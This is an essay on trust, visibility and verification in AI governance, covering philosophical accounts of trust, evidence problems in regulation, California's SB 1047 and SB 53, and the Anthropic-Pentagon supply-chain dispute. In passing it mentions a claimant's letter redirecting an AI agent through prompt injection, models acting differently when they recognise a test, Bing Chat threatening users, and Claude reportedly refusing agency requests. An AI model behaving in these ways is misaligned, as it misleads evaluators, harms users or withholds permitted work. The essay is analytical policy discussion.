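# Trust, visibility and verification in AI governance: whether decision-makers can see enough of AI systems to act

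## What trust, reliance, visibility and verification mean

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, contracts and institutions through which societies decide who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. Much of it consists of decisions by public officials, who may license, restrict or buy a system, or leave it alone. The companies that build AI systems know far more about them than the officials do, so the officials' decisions rest partly on what others have told them. Philosophers, auditors and engineers have terms for this situation, but people in AI policy often use them interchangeably and then disagree about what a given test or document has established.

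Suppose an official in a ministry that pays disability benefits has to decide whether the ministry may deploy a vendor's AI agent. The agent would read claimants' files, write to them for missing documents and update their records. It is built on a model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more of it. The vendor may have licensed the model from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Ordinary software around the model fetches files, stores what has happened so far and carries out actions. The model and this software together make up the deployed system. The working definition in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) counts a system as an agent when a language model can influence what the system does next. In Alglave's example, a grandmother is renewing her passport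 through an AI interface when the doorbell rings. One component retrieves the guidance on photographs, another records how far she had got, and others fill in the form and file it.

Unless the official can check, she takes at least the following on somebody's word:

- that the agent opens only the files it needs, and sends nothing in them elsewhere;
- that it applies the ministry's rules correctly in cases nobody tried during the demonstration;
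- that a sentence inside a claimant's letter cannot redirect it (language models, as Alglave notes, can disregard their instructions and do not clearly separate instructions from content);
- that the model running next spring is the one the vendor tested;
- that the vendor will report a fault even when the report could cost it the contract;
- that a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses can reach a person with the power to put it right, and that staff can take over by hand if the system fails.

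An engineer could settle the first item with a good log of the agent's behaviour, but no such log would help settle the fifth, which is about what a company will do later, under pressure.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, whereas mere reliance can rest on their habits, fears or other convenient motives. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves, so they still rely on the shop but no longer trust it. Kant's neighbours used his regular routine as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She also describes it as a relation between three things,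 in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and B has discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way even if he meant it kindly.

Baier's account partly fits a company. Her shopkeeper takes precautions against poisoners because he wants profits, and customers can rely on that. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that costs him nothing. The benefits vendor is similar. The official relies on the vendor's fear of losing the contract, and trusts the vendor only to the extent that she counts on its staff to care about claimants when no penalty threatens. The account fits a regulator better, since the public does give it discretion within a remit, and a regulator that exceeds its remit resembles the babysitter. The account fits a model worst, and Baier (1991),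 in *Trust*, herself used a "well-programmed robot" to illustrate dependability that falls short of trustworthiness.

Critics have objected to explaining trust in terms of good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the main objections, which are that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The difficulty is greater for institutions, because it is hard to say what good will would mean for a company with several thousand employees.

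In *Internet Capital* (2004), the political theorist Russell Hardin says that I trust you when we have a continuing relationship and I am quite sure that you value it enough to want to keep it going. You then have your own reason to look after my interests, so you "encapsulate" them in yours. Hardin adds that trust needs a real risk of default, so it would be pointless to speak of trusting someone who obeys us at gunpoint.

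The encapsulated-interest account fits a vendor that hopes for a contract renewal, but it faces an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them near him to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to keep them, and ignores the one they do not know he is violating. The objection applies almost unchanged to procurement. A vendor has good reason to serve the interests that the ministry can see it serving, such as cost and speed, and much less reason to serve an interest whose neglect the ministry would never discover. Encapsulated interest is therefore the weakest basis for trust in the matters that the official cannot check, where the official most needs to rely on the vendor.

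Hardin says nobody can be in vast numbers of such relationships, so an ordinary citizen has none with a regulator. The companies it supervises may deal with it every month, and the regulator could come to encapsulate their interests before the public's. An AI model has no relationship that it stands to lose in Hardin's sense, so on his account too it can at most be dependable.

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and former president of the British Academy, shifted the focus from trust to trustworthiness. In a lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures measure attitudes, so a patient cannot use them to decide whether to believe a particular doctor about a particular operation. Untrustworthy people also have every reason to hide their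 untrustworthiness. The practical aim is to place trust well, by trusting only the trustworthy and usually judging one claim or commitment at a time. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) lists the standards for trustworthiness as honesty, competence, and reliability in both, and observes that more trust would hardly have helped the clients of the fraudster Bernie Madoff.

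All three standards (competence, honesty and reliability) apply to a company, and the official can test each separately, for instance by checking whether the vendor's earlier statements about error rates were accurate. Competence and reliability also apply fairly easily to a model. Honesty is harder to apply, since it seems to require that the model have beliefs it could misreport. For a regulator, competence is often the standard in doubt, because its staff may be consistently honest and still not understand what they supervise.

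O'Neill's approach is the most usable of the three for officials, because it requires evidence about particular claims, and they can look for that evidence. It also allows plain working definitions. Trust means depending on another party to act well when one cannot or does not check. Reliance means depending on something to behave predictably, without assuming anything about its good will. Trustworthiness means actually being competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anyone believes it.

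### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Some philosophers consider "trust in AI" a category mistake. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises Ryan's version of the argument, which covers several accounts of trust. A "rational" account bases trust only on predictions from past performance. AI can meet that standard, but so can an employer who behaves decently for fear of social sanction, and Ryan concludes that the account describes reliance rather than trust. "Affective" accounts require good will, and "normative" ones require a party who can bear moral responsibility. Ryan argues that AI has no good will and cannot bear moral responsibility, which falls on developers and users. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Baier and Hardin to argue similarly that an AI system, unlike a human clinician, has no good will towards patients and no motivation to act in their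 interests. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and connected the term with ethics washing, the use of ethical language as cover.

Those who defend speaking of trust in AI do so in different ways. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" in a broader sense, partly because people already do so in everyday speech and partly because the word seems to fit some cases. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) likens our relationship with AI partly to our relationships with other people and partly to those with social systems and organisations, which people commonly say they trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which a person relies on the technology and trusts its supplier.

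The sceptics are right that an official shouldn't blame an AI agent for betraying the ministry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* still uses the word "trust", but it concedes that "trustworthy AI" frameworks risk making the technology seem human. If responsibility falls on developers, though, the official still has to decide whether to trust them, as the duality view holds. The two camps therefore give her nearly the same advice, which is to ask whether the system behaves predictably and whether the supplier is honest and competent.

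The first of those questions remains difficult even without the word "trust". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Those results then give little reason to rely on the model, whether or not a machine can have good will.

### Visibility, verification, monitoring and assurance

When an official cannot or should not simply trust the vendor, she needs information and a way to check it. For example, the vendor may claim that the agent opens only the file of the claimant whose case it is handling.

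Visibility is what a decision-maker can find out about which AI systems exist, where they are used, and what they do. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, points out that procurement needs visibility as much as regulation does, and that a decision not to regulate should also be informed. The benefits official has a fair amount of visibility if she knows that the agent runs in four regional offices, which databases it can reach, and that a log records every file it opens. She can know all this without knowing whether the vendor's claim is true.

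Verification means establishing whether a claim is true without relying on the word of the party making it. The ministry's engineers could run the agent on a thousand dummy cases and compare the files it opened with the files each case required. They would need a log that the ministry's own database keeps and the vendor cannot edit, because using the vendor's log would mean relying on the vendor's word. Bucknall adds that outside evaluators must confirm that the model they are testing is the one they think it is. Even then, the engineers would have verified the claim only for one version, on one date, in the cases they tried.

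Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of a system or organisation while it operates. Here it would mean running the same comparison every night on real cases, which might catch a change that arrived with an update in March. It would not stop the agent from opening the wrong file. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which works at the level of policy or looks back at what has happened. A permission setting that puts other claimants' files out of the agent's reach is a control. Reviewing the log afterwards is oversight, and they add that it helps only if the review can recognise a fault when the log contains one. (Monitoring also sits awkwardly with trust, since past some point the more closely one party watches another, the less it is trusting.)

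Assurance is the justified confidence a person gains in a claim from evidence and from checks that someone else has done. The minister will read an auditor's two-page summary instead of the log, and whether it gives her assurance depends on how the auditor worked, who paid the auditor, and whether she can follow the summary. O'Neill describes audit as this kind of second-order evidence, and warns that a system of accountability can improve an institution's conduct without giving outsiders anything they can use. A minister may also continue to feel assured by a report on a version of the agent that the vendor replaced months ago, even though her confidence is no longer justified.

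### Who has to trust whom

The benefits case involves a claimant, a ministry and a vendor. AI governance involves more parties, and Baier's form, "A trusts B with C", is a convenient way to set them out.

| Who depends | On whom | For what | Why checking is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Government | Keeping harmful systems out of use, correcting wrong decisions, using AI lawfully itself | Citizens see the outcome of their own case and seldom the system behind it |
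| Government | Developer | Describing models accurately, disclosing faults, keeping safety commitments | The developer holds the models, most test results and much of the expertise |
| Developer | Government | Guarding trade secrets, applying rules evenly, not misusing its access to models | Governments change, and some of their uses of AI are secret |
| Developer | Rival developer | Observing shared safety limits when breaking them would bring a lead | Rivals hide their research from one another |
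| State | Rival state | Keeping agreed limits on development or military use | An inspection may expose secrets, and no higher authority can enforce the agreement |

These trust relationships depend on one another. A claimant who has never heard of the vendor trusts the ministry with her file, but her trust can be no better founded than the ministry's evidence about the vendor. Debates about AI policy focus on whether governments can trust developers, but developers also take a risk when they give officials unreleased models or details of their security. What they volunteer will depend on what they expect officials to do with it.

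Hardin's account suits a ministry and its long-standing supplier, but it fits two rival developers poorly because each may gain when the other falls behind. Good will is also scarce between hostile states, though Baier notes that people do trust declared enemies not to fire on a white flag. That trust covers one clearly defined act, and everyone can see a breach. A promise not to train a certain kind of model may be harder to define, and a breach may go unseen, which is one reason rival states would want verification.

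### Some technical terms and institutions

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, so developers of the most capable models usually guard the weights closely. An outside assessor without access to them has to work through whatever interface the developer provides. Chain of thought is the text in which some models work through a problem before they answer. People can read it for signs of trouble, although it may not faithfully reflect what produced the answer. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. The difference between model and system matters because an evaluation of the model alone would not show the benefits official which files her ministry's installation allows it to open.

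Four organisations that carry out or oversee such work come up often in AI governance. METR is an American non-profit that measures, among other things, the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government that tests frontier models, in some cases before their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the four with a statute to enforce, and it supervises the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models.

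## The argument that AI governance stalls for lack of trust

The benefits official can refuse to buy. A legislature that cannot make up its mind about frontier models is in a different position, because the models stay on sale while it hesitates. One common explanation for the hesitation is that officials cannot trust what developers tell them and have no way to check it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

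1. A binding decision about an AI system needs evidence of what the system does.
2. The developer holds most of that evidence.
3. The developer's own account is not enough, because the developer gains from a favourable one.
4. Checking the account needs access, which the developer grants only to those it trusts with its secrets.
5. Those who could compel access wait for evidence that compulsion is needed.

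On this argument, nobody decides because officials need access to AI systems to get the evidence that would justify demanding that access. This loop holds only if every premise is true, and several are weaker than they look.

### The premises examined

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for evidence before a binding decision (premise 1) when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, writing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this requirement suits some rules and not others. They call a rule substantive if it limits what developers can do with their systems, and a process rule if it limits how developers go about their work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A government should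 know a good deal about an ingredient before banning it, but it can require labels while knowing very little. Similarly, it can require developers to register every model above a certain training cost without first finding out what those models do.

Liability seems to need even less, since a legislature can make developers pay for harm without predicting which harms will occur. But the person harmed then has to prove the case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over people seeking evidence from them, including access to the model, the training data, internal documents and the logs of what the system did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tracing harm to a design choice is harder still when a developer, an application builder, a deployer and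 a user may all share responsibility. Liability therefore moves much of the need for evidence from regulators to courts. Premise 1 holds for decisions about a particular system, such as whether the ministry may deploy this agent, but fails for rules about registration, record-keeping and reporting.

Developers do hold most of the evidence about how they built a model (premise 2). They know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how the model performed on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Outsiders have the least evidence about systems that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*,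 observe that internal use brings none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that follow a public release regardless of what the company discloses.

Evidence about what a model does once people are using it is more widely available. Users discovered in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, although Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. The benefits ministry would also have its own case files and appeals. But nobody has some of the evidence that officials would most like to see, so developers could not provide it by opening their files. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it produced a given output, and they cannot give a robust, quantified assurance that it will avoid a particular harm.

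A developer clearly has reason to describe its product favorably (premise 3). In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework for the most capable models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that under the proposal's transparency provisions a developer would write its own safety framework, write the report on it, and decide what to redact for security or trade secrecy. An annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. The evidence may also never be written down. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court.

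Still, developers sometimes report against their own interest. In 2025 several said that testing could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Such an admission deserves more weight than a boast because it can lead to restrictions. But customers can also take it as a sign that the model is powerful, and it gives no assurance about anything the company left out. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of each report with a regulator, who could check for omissions.

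Premise 4 describes most outside access today. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies test models before release under voluntary agreements, and developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they share, including intellectual property and the security of the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a rule's claims would need for checking and the access that independent checkers have. They looked closely at seven laws and guidelines, and in none of them did the available access match every claim. (Their ratings involve judgement about what access a checker ought to expect, as they acknowledge.)

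Nuclear plants, drug makers and banks also have secrets, but they give inspectors access because the law requires it, whether or not they trust the inspectors. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Bank examiners read confidential loan files. The law also requires the inspectors to keep what they learn confidential. Premise 4 is therefore true only where nobody compels access, as between rival states.

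The argument therefore rests on premise 5, for which Kwon and Casper offer the best support. They describe a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let federal officials request code, training data and model weights from developers. But the officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and they would have no sign that a powerful model existed if a company used it only internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state. The state then knows who these developers are, but not what they run internally. The Act also shows that a legislature can start to address this circular problem without first proving that any model is dangerous.

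Legislatures have passed AI laws without waiting for conclusive evidence. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea passed its AI Basic Act that December, and California followed with SB 53 in 2025. The argument is therefore wrong to conclude that nobody decides. A weaker conclusion still holds: legislators mostly pass rules they can write without knowing much about any system, and put off rules that would give them that knowledge. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions on 15 measures for producing evidence. None fully required independent risk assessments, and only China, the EU and South Korea did so in part.

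### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the best-known account of why officials have to act on poor evidence. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems are improving quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If officials act early, they may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

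Rules based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, illustrate the drawback of acting early. Several governments used training compute to decide which models their rules would cover. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computation while it works out an answer, which a threshold based on training does not count. Waiting has drawbacks too, partly because AI changes faster than law. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so evidence that seemed solid at the start may describe models that nobody uses by the end.

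The dilemma overlaps with the trust argument, but more trust between officials and developers would only ease it, not remove it. Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties into gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Only the information asymmetries concern what developers know and withhold. Even if developers disclosed everything, tests before release would still often fail to predict behaviour in use, and companies would still lose market share when they delayed a release for more testing.

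### Evidence-based AI policy and its critics

One response to limited evidence is to hold back from strong measures until there is more. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took roughly this position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. They proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of possible interventions, and a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions.

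Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure, so they find a model's openly prejudiced statements more readily than its subtler associations. Past evidence is also a poor guide to unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. They recall that tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. The milestones are also so vague that existing reports arguably already meet them.

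They also point out that five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not specify which. The undisclosed affiliations are a reason to read the article with care, but they do not show that its evidentiary standard is wrong.

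The critics propose passing process rules now. Their 15 measures, which include registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having third parties assess risks, would all produce evidence for later decisions. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner. In response to the worry that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded people that heavier regulation was needed.

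By July 2025 the advocates had moved somewhat closer to their critics. They acknowledged the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, and they urged policymakers to require more disclosure from major developers, encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal action. Bommasani and Casper both later joined the writing group of the 2026 safety report. The two sides still partly disagree about thresholds. Advocates warn against relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide whom a rule covers. Critics accept that these measures are crude but think they do little harm when the only consequence is some unnecessary paperwork.

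The harder disagreement is about which rules count as committal. The critics list outside risk assessments among process rules, which is right if the assessments only have to be reported. But if a regulator can stop a release because of what an assessor finds, the assessment works like a conditional ban, and an advocate of the high standard could fairly ask for evidence first. Assessments may also burden companies with more than paperwork. Khan compares audits and tests before release to a tollbooth that a start-up meets as it tries to join the frontier. The critics' distinction is useful, but it gives the least guidance on outside checks with consequences, the kind of check that officials lack, according to the trust argument.

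### Interests, values and the fear of losing a race

A rival explanation of the stall is that officials often know enough to act but disagree about what they want or fear falling behind. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, makes a version of this case for frontier model development, though he thinks governments can and already do regulate how people use AI within their own countries. He argues that states abandon agreements once compliance becomes expensive, citing the repeated failure to meet emissions targets. He also argues that because AI brings military advantages, a state that accepts limits while its adversaries do not accepts a strategic loss, and that oncologists and farmers would object to restraint, as well as technology companies.

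Recent American policy gives him some support. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and its terms may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Koonin reports that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. That reason is unrelated to a shortage of evidence. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that misaligned incentives and coordination problems persist "even when evidence is available", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) declines to call scientific progress the main bottleneck to managing risk.

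The rival explanation, fear of losing a race, also rests partly on distrust, since a state would worry less about restraining itself if it could see its rivals doing the same. Koonin in effect accepts this by listing verification as the first of his constraints. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks from the outside like one doing ordinary commercial work.

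Regulation is also not always against developers' interests. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would make government testing before release mandatory, and days later Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Self-interest can explain some of this. Khan notes that under OpenAI's version the government's evaluator could not block a release, a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline, and the federal framework would displace state laws. Anthropic's version is harder to explain by self-interest.

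If a lack of evidence is the obstacle, the parties should shift their positions when evidence arrives, whereas if the obstacle is interests or values, they should keep disagreeing even when they accept the same facts. Two American cases allow a rough test of the two explanations.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 1047 would have required third-party safety determinations and a means of shutting models down, and imposed civil penalties. Its opponents mixed arguments about evidence with arguments about interests. In an open letter to Newsom, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and raised concerns about American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* followed in June 2025. Citing the evidence dilemma,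 it explored public transparency, third-party researcher access and adverse event reporting as ways to generate evidence.

SB 53 became law that September. It keeps the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk and makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The third-party determination has gone. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in the law, under which the state receives quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but not the test data behind them. (Seth and Sankarapu say that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties as well. That appears to be a mistake, since Khan describes the law as in force with penalties of its own.)

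A governor rejected a demanding bill for lack of evidence, a study recommended ways to gather it, and the legislature passed a law that does so. The trust argument seems to fit this sequence, but it does not easily explain why the law dropped outside checks. A state short of evidence has most reason to keep them, because they produce evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. They are also among the requirements that companies have most reason to resist, and Seth and Sankarapu report that industry welcomed the new law's flexibility.

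There is a respectable argument that the United States is not ready for outside checks, but that would be a reason to phase them in rather than leave them out. Khan notes that the country has no certified profession of AI assessors and no agreed methods for some of the most important tests, and a worthless certificate might be worse than none. The evidence dilemma explains California's turn to disclosure reasonably well, but companies' interests and worries about competitiveness seem to better explain the loss of the outside checks. One bill is not enough to settle the matter, because SB 1047 may have been rejected as a package, without any objection to the outside checks.

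### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The two sides later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Secretary of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the department to keep the company's products out of defence contracts.

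Each side was being asked to rely on what the other would do later. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful purposes", it would have depended on the government's reading of the law, and it would probably have had little way to see how the model was used. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. The department had some grounds for this worry, since Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

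Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product or add unwanted functions to it. The appeals court asked only whether the Secretary's view was reasonable, and did not require that Anthropic meant harm.

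The courts also read the department's motives differently, although they had the same record. The California judge saw punishment for Anthropic's public statements about AI, while the appeals court saw a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, but the designation the court upheld remains in force.

Evidence about Claude mattered less than one might expect. The government claimed that Anthropic could manipulate its version of the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government later abandoned this claim. The designation survived anyway, because the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had also resolved the earlier refusals. These developments should have narrowed the dispute if it was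 mainly about how the system behaved, but they did not.

Better verification could have eased some of the distrust. Tests in realistic exercises might have reassured the department that Claude would not stop working at a critical moment, and usage logs open to an agreed third party might have reassured Anthropic about surveillance. Neither would have settled whether a supplier has the authority to forbid the government a lawful use. The appeals court sided with the department on that question. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reads the ruling as allowing the department to treat a supplier's restrictions on use as a supply-chain risk in themselves.

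Distrust did not lead to a stall either. The department made a binding decision on evidence that the court reviewed only for reasonableness, because a buyer can exclude a supplier it distrusts. A regulator that distrusts a developer usually has to justify restricting everyone's use of the product, and the product stays on the market until the regulator does so.

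## How much evidence a decision needs

How much evidence an official needs to buy or regulate an AI system depends particularly on what else she could do, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and whether she could undo the decision later.

The benefits official could approve the agent for limited use, letting it draft letters in one office while a clerk reads each one before it goes out. The worst likely mistake would then be a bad draft, so a few weeks' trial may be enough evidence. She would need far more evidence before letting the agent refuse claims by itself, and more still before giving it medical files, because the ministry can reverse a wrong refusal but cannot take back a leaked file. Turning the agent down also has a drawback, since claimants would keep waiting as long as they do now.

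### When to restrict

Suppose an official must either permit a model or restrict it. Let *p* be the probability that the model would do serious harm if she permitted it, and *L* the loss that a restriction would avoid in that case. Let *C* be the cost of restricting, which people bear whether or not the model is dangerous. Permitting the model has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and restricting it costs *C*. Restricting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when

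*p* > *C* / *L*

A decision-maker should restrict an AI system when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of restricting it divided by the loss avoided. If restricting it costs $50 million and would avoid a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 5%.

The loss avoided by restricting a model may be much smaller than the harm done with it, because attackers may be able to do the same damage with another model. Whether a decision can be reversed also affects *L*. An official who can have a hosted model switched off within hours mainly risks the harm done before she notices a problem, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

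The rule is hard to apply because officials rarely know *p* or *L*. When the possible loss is a catastrophe, the threshold may be one in a million, and no realistic number of trouble-free tests could show that the probability is lower than that. The rule also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them, and a developer's lost sales may not deserve the same weight as injuries to strangers. An official who permits a model can still use the rule to work out how low a probability of harm she must be assuming, and then consider whether she believes it.

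### What a passed test is worth

In this invented example, 100 of every 1,000 models like the one the official is assessing are dangerous, so before any test she puts the probability of danger at 10%. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Of the 1,000 models, 20 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous. A weaker test also wrongly flags 5% of safe models but catches only 30% of dangerous ones.

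| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | about 2.3% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | about 7.6% |

With a threshold of 5%, the official should permit a model that passes the stronger test and restrict one that passes the weaker test. The developer could truthfully tell her in both cases that its model had passed, so she also needs to know what share of dangerous models the test would catch. That is hard to establish, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But she does not need a precise figure. In this example the two choices are equally good if the test catches 55% of dangerous models, so she only needs to know whether the true share is higher or lower.

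Her decision also depends on her starting estimate. A colleague who started at 25% would still be at about 6.6% after the model passed the stronger test, and would restrict it. The two officials could agree about the test and still disagree about the model, so publishing more details of the test would not resolve their disagreement.

Without the stronger test, the official would restrict the model at a cost of $50 million, because 10% is above her threshold. With it, she would permit models that pass and restrict the rest. Per model tested, dangerous models that pass would cost an average of $20 million, and restricting all the models that fail would cost an average of $6.25 million. The test therefore saves her an average of $23.75 million per model, and she should accept up to that much in fees and delay.

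The weaker test is worth nothing to her because she would restrict the model whether a pass left the probability at 7.6% or a flag raised it to 40%. Decision theorists call this the value of information: evidence is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the choice. If her threshold were 20%, she would permit the model without the test, and the test would be worth something because a flag would change her decision.

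The principle offers a way to judge the calls for more research that Casper and his colleagues distrust. Someone who wants to wait can reasonably be asked which finding would change the decision, and how long it would take to get. If no finding would, waiting only prolongs whatever arrangement is in place. (Evidence that leaves one official's choice unchanged may still help a court, a legislature or the next official, so a test can be worth running even when she should not wait for it.)

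### Ways to act on partial evidence

Officials can also change the options so that a mistake does less harm or produces evidence. In a staged release, a developer offers a model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave access first to 12 partners and then to about 40 more American companies, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. But trusted users are a poor sample. A bank patching its own software will not try what a criminal would, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that wider access will be safe. Somebody also has to choose the first users. With Mythos, foreign governments and businesses that wanted to secure their own software were left asking for access.

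A conditional licence permits a system while its owner meets certain conditions. It reduces the possible loss because the regulator can withdraw permission, but only if the regulator would notice a breach, which depends on how often it inspects and what penalties it can impose. The threat of withdrawal also weakens with time, since the benefits ministry, for example, can hardly switch the agent off once it has let its clerks go.

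An expiry date on a rule makes someone review it, which is useful when models change every few months. But renewal can become a formality, and a protection people still need may lapse because the legislature is busy. Companies are also reluctant to rely on a permission that may expire.

Liability leaves the decision to the developer, which knows most about the risk, and makes it pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance adds an insurer, which has a reason to inspect because its own money is at stake. But liability cases are difficult to prove. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so liability deters least where the possible losses are largest. Insurers, in turn, have little claims history for pricing rare disasters.

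The precautionary approach is to restrict first when the harm could be grave and permanent, even if nobody can estimate its probability. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, makes the related argument that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should put great effort into keeping society's options open. The objection to precaution is that restricting can also be dangerous. A model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, so a rule against taking any grave, unmeasured risk would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

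### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

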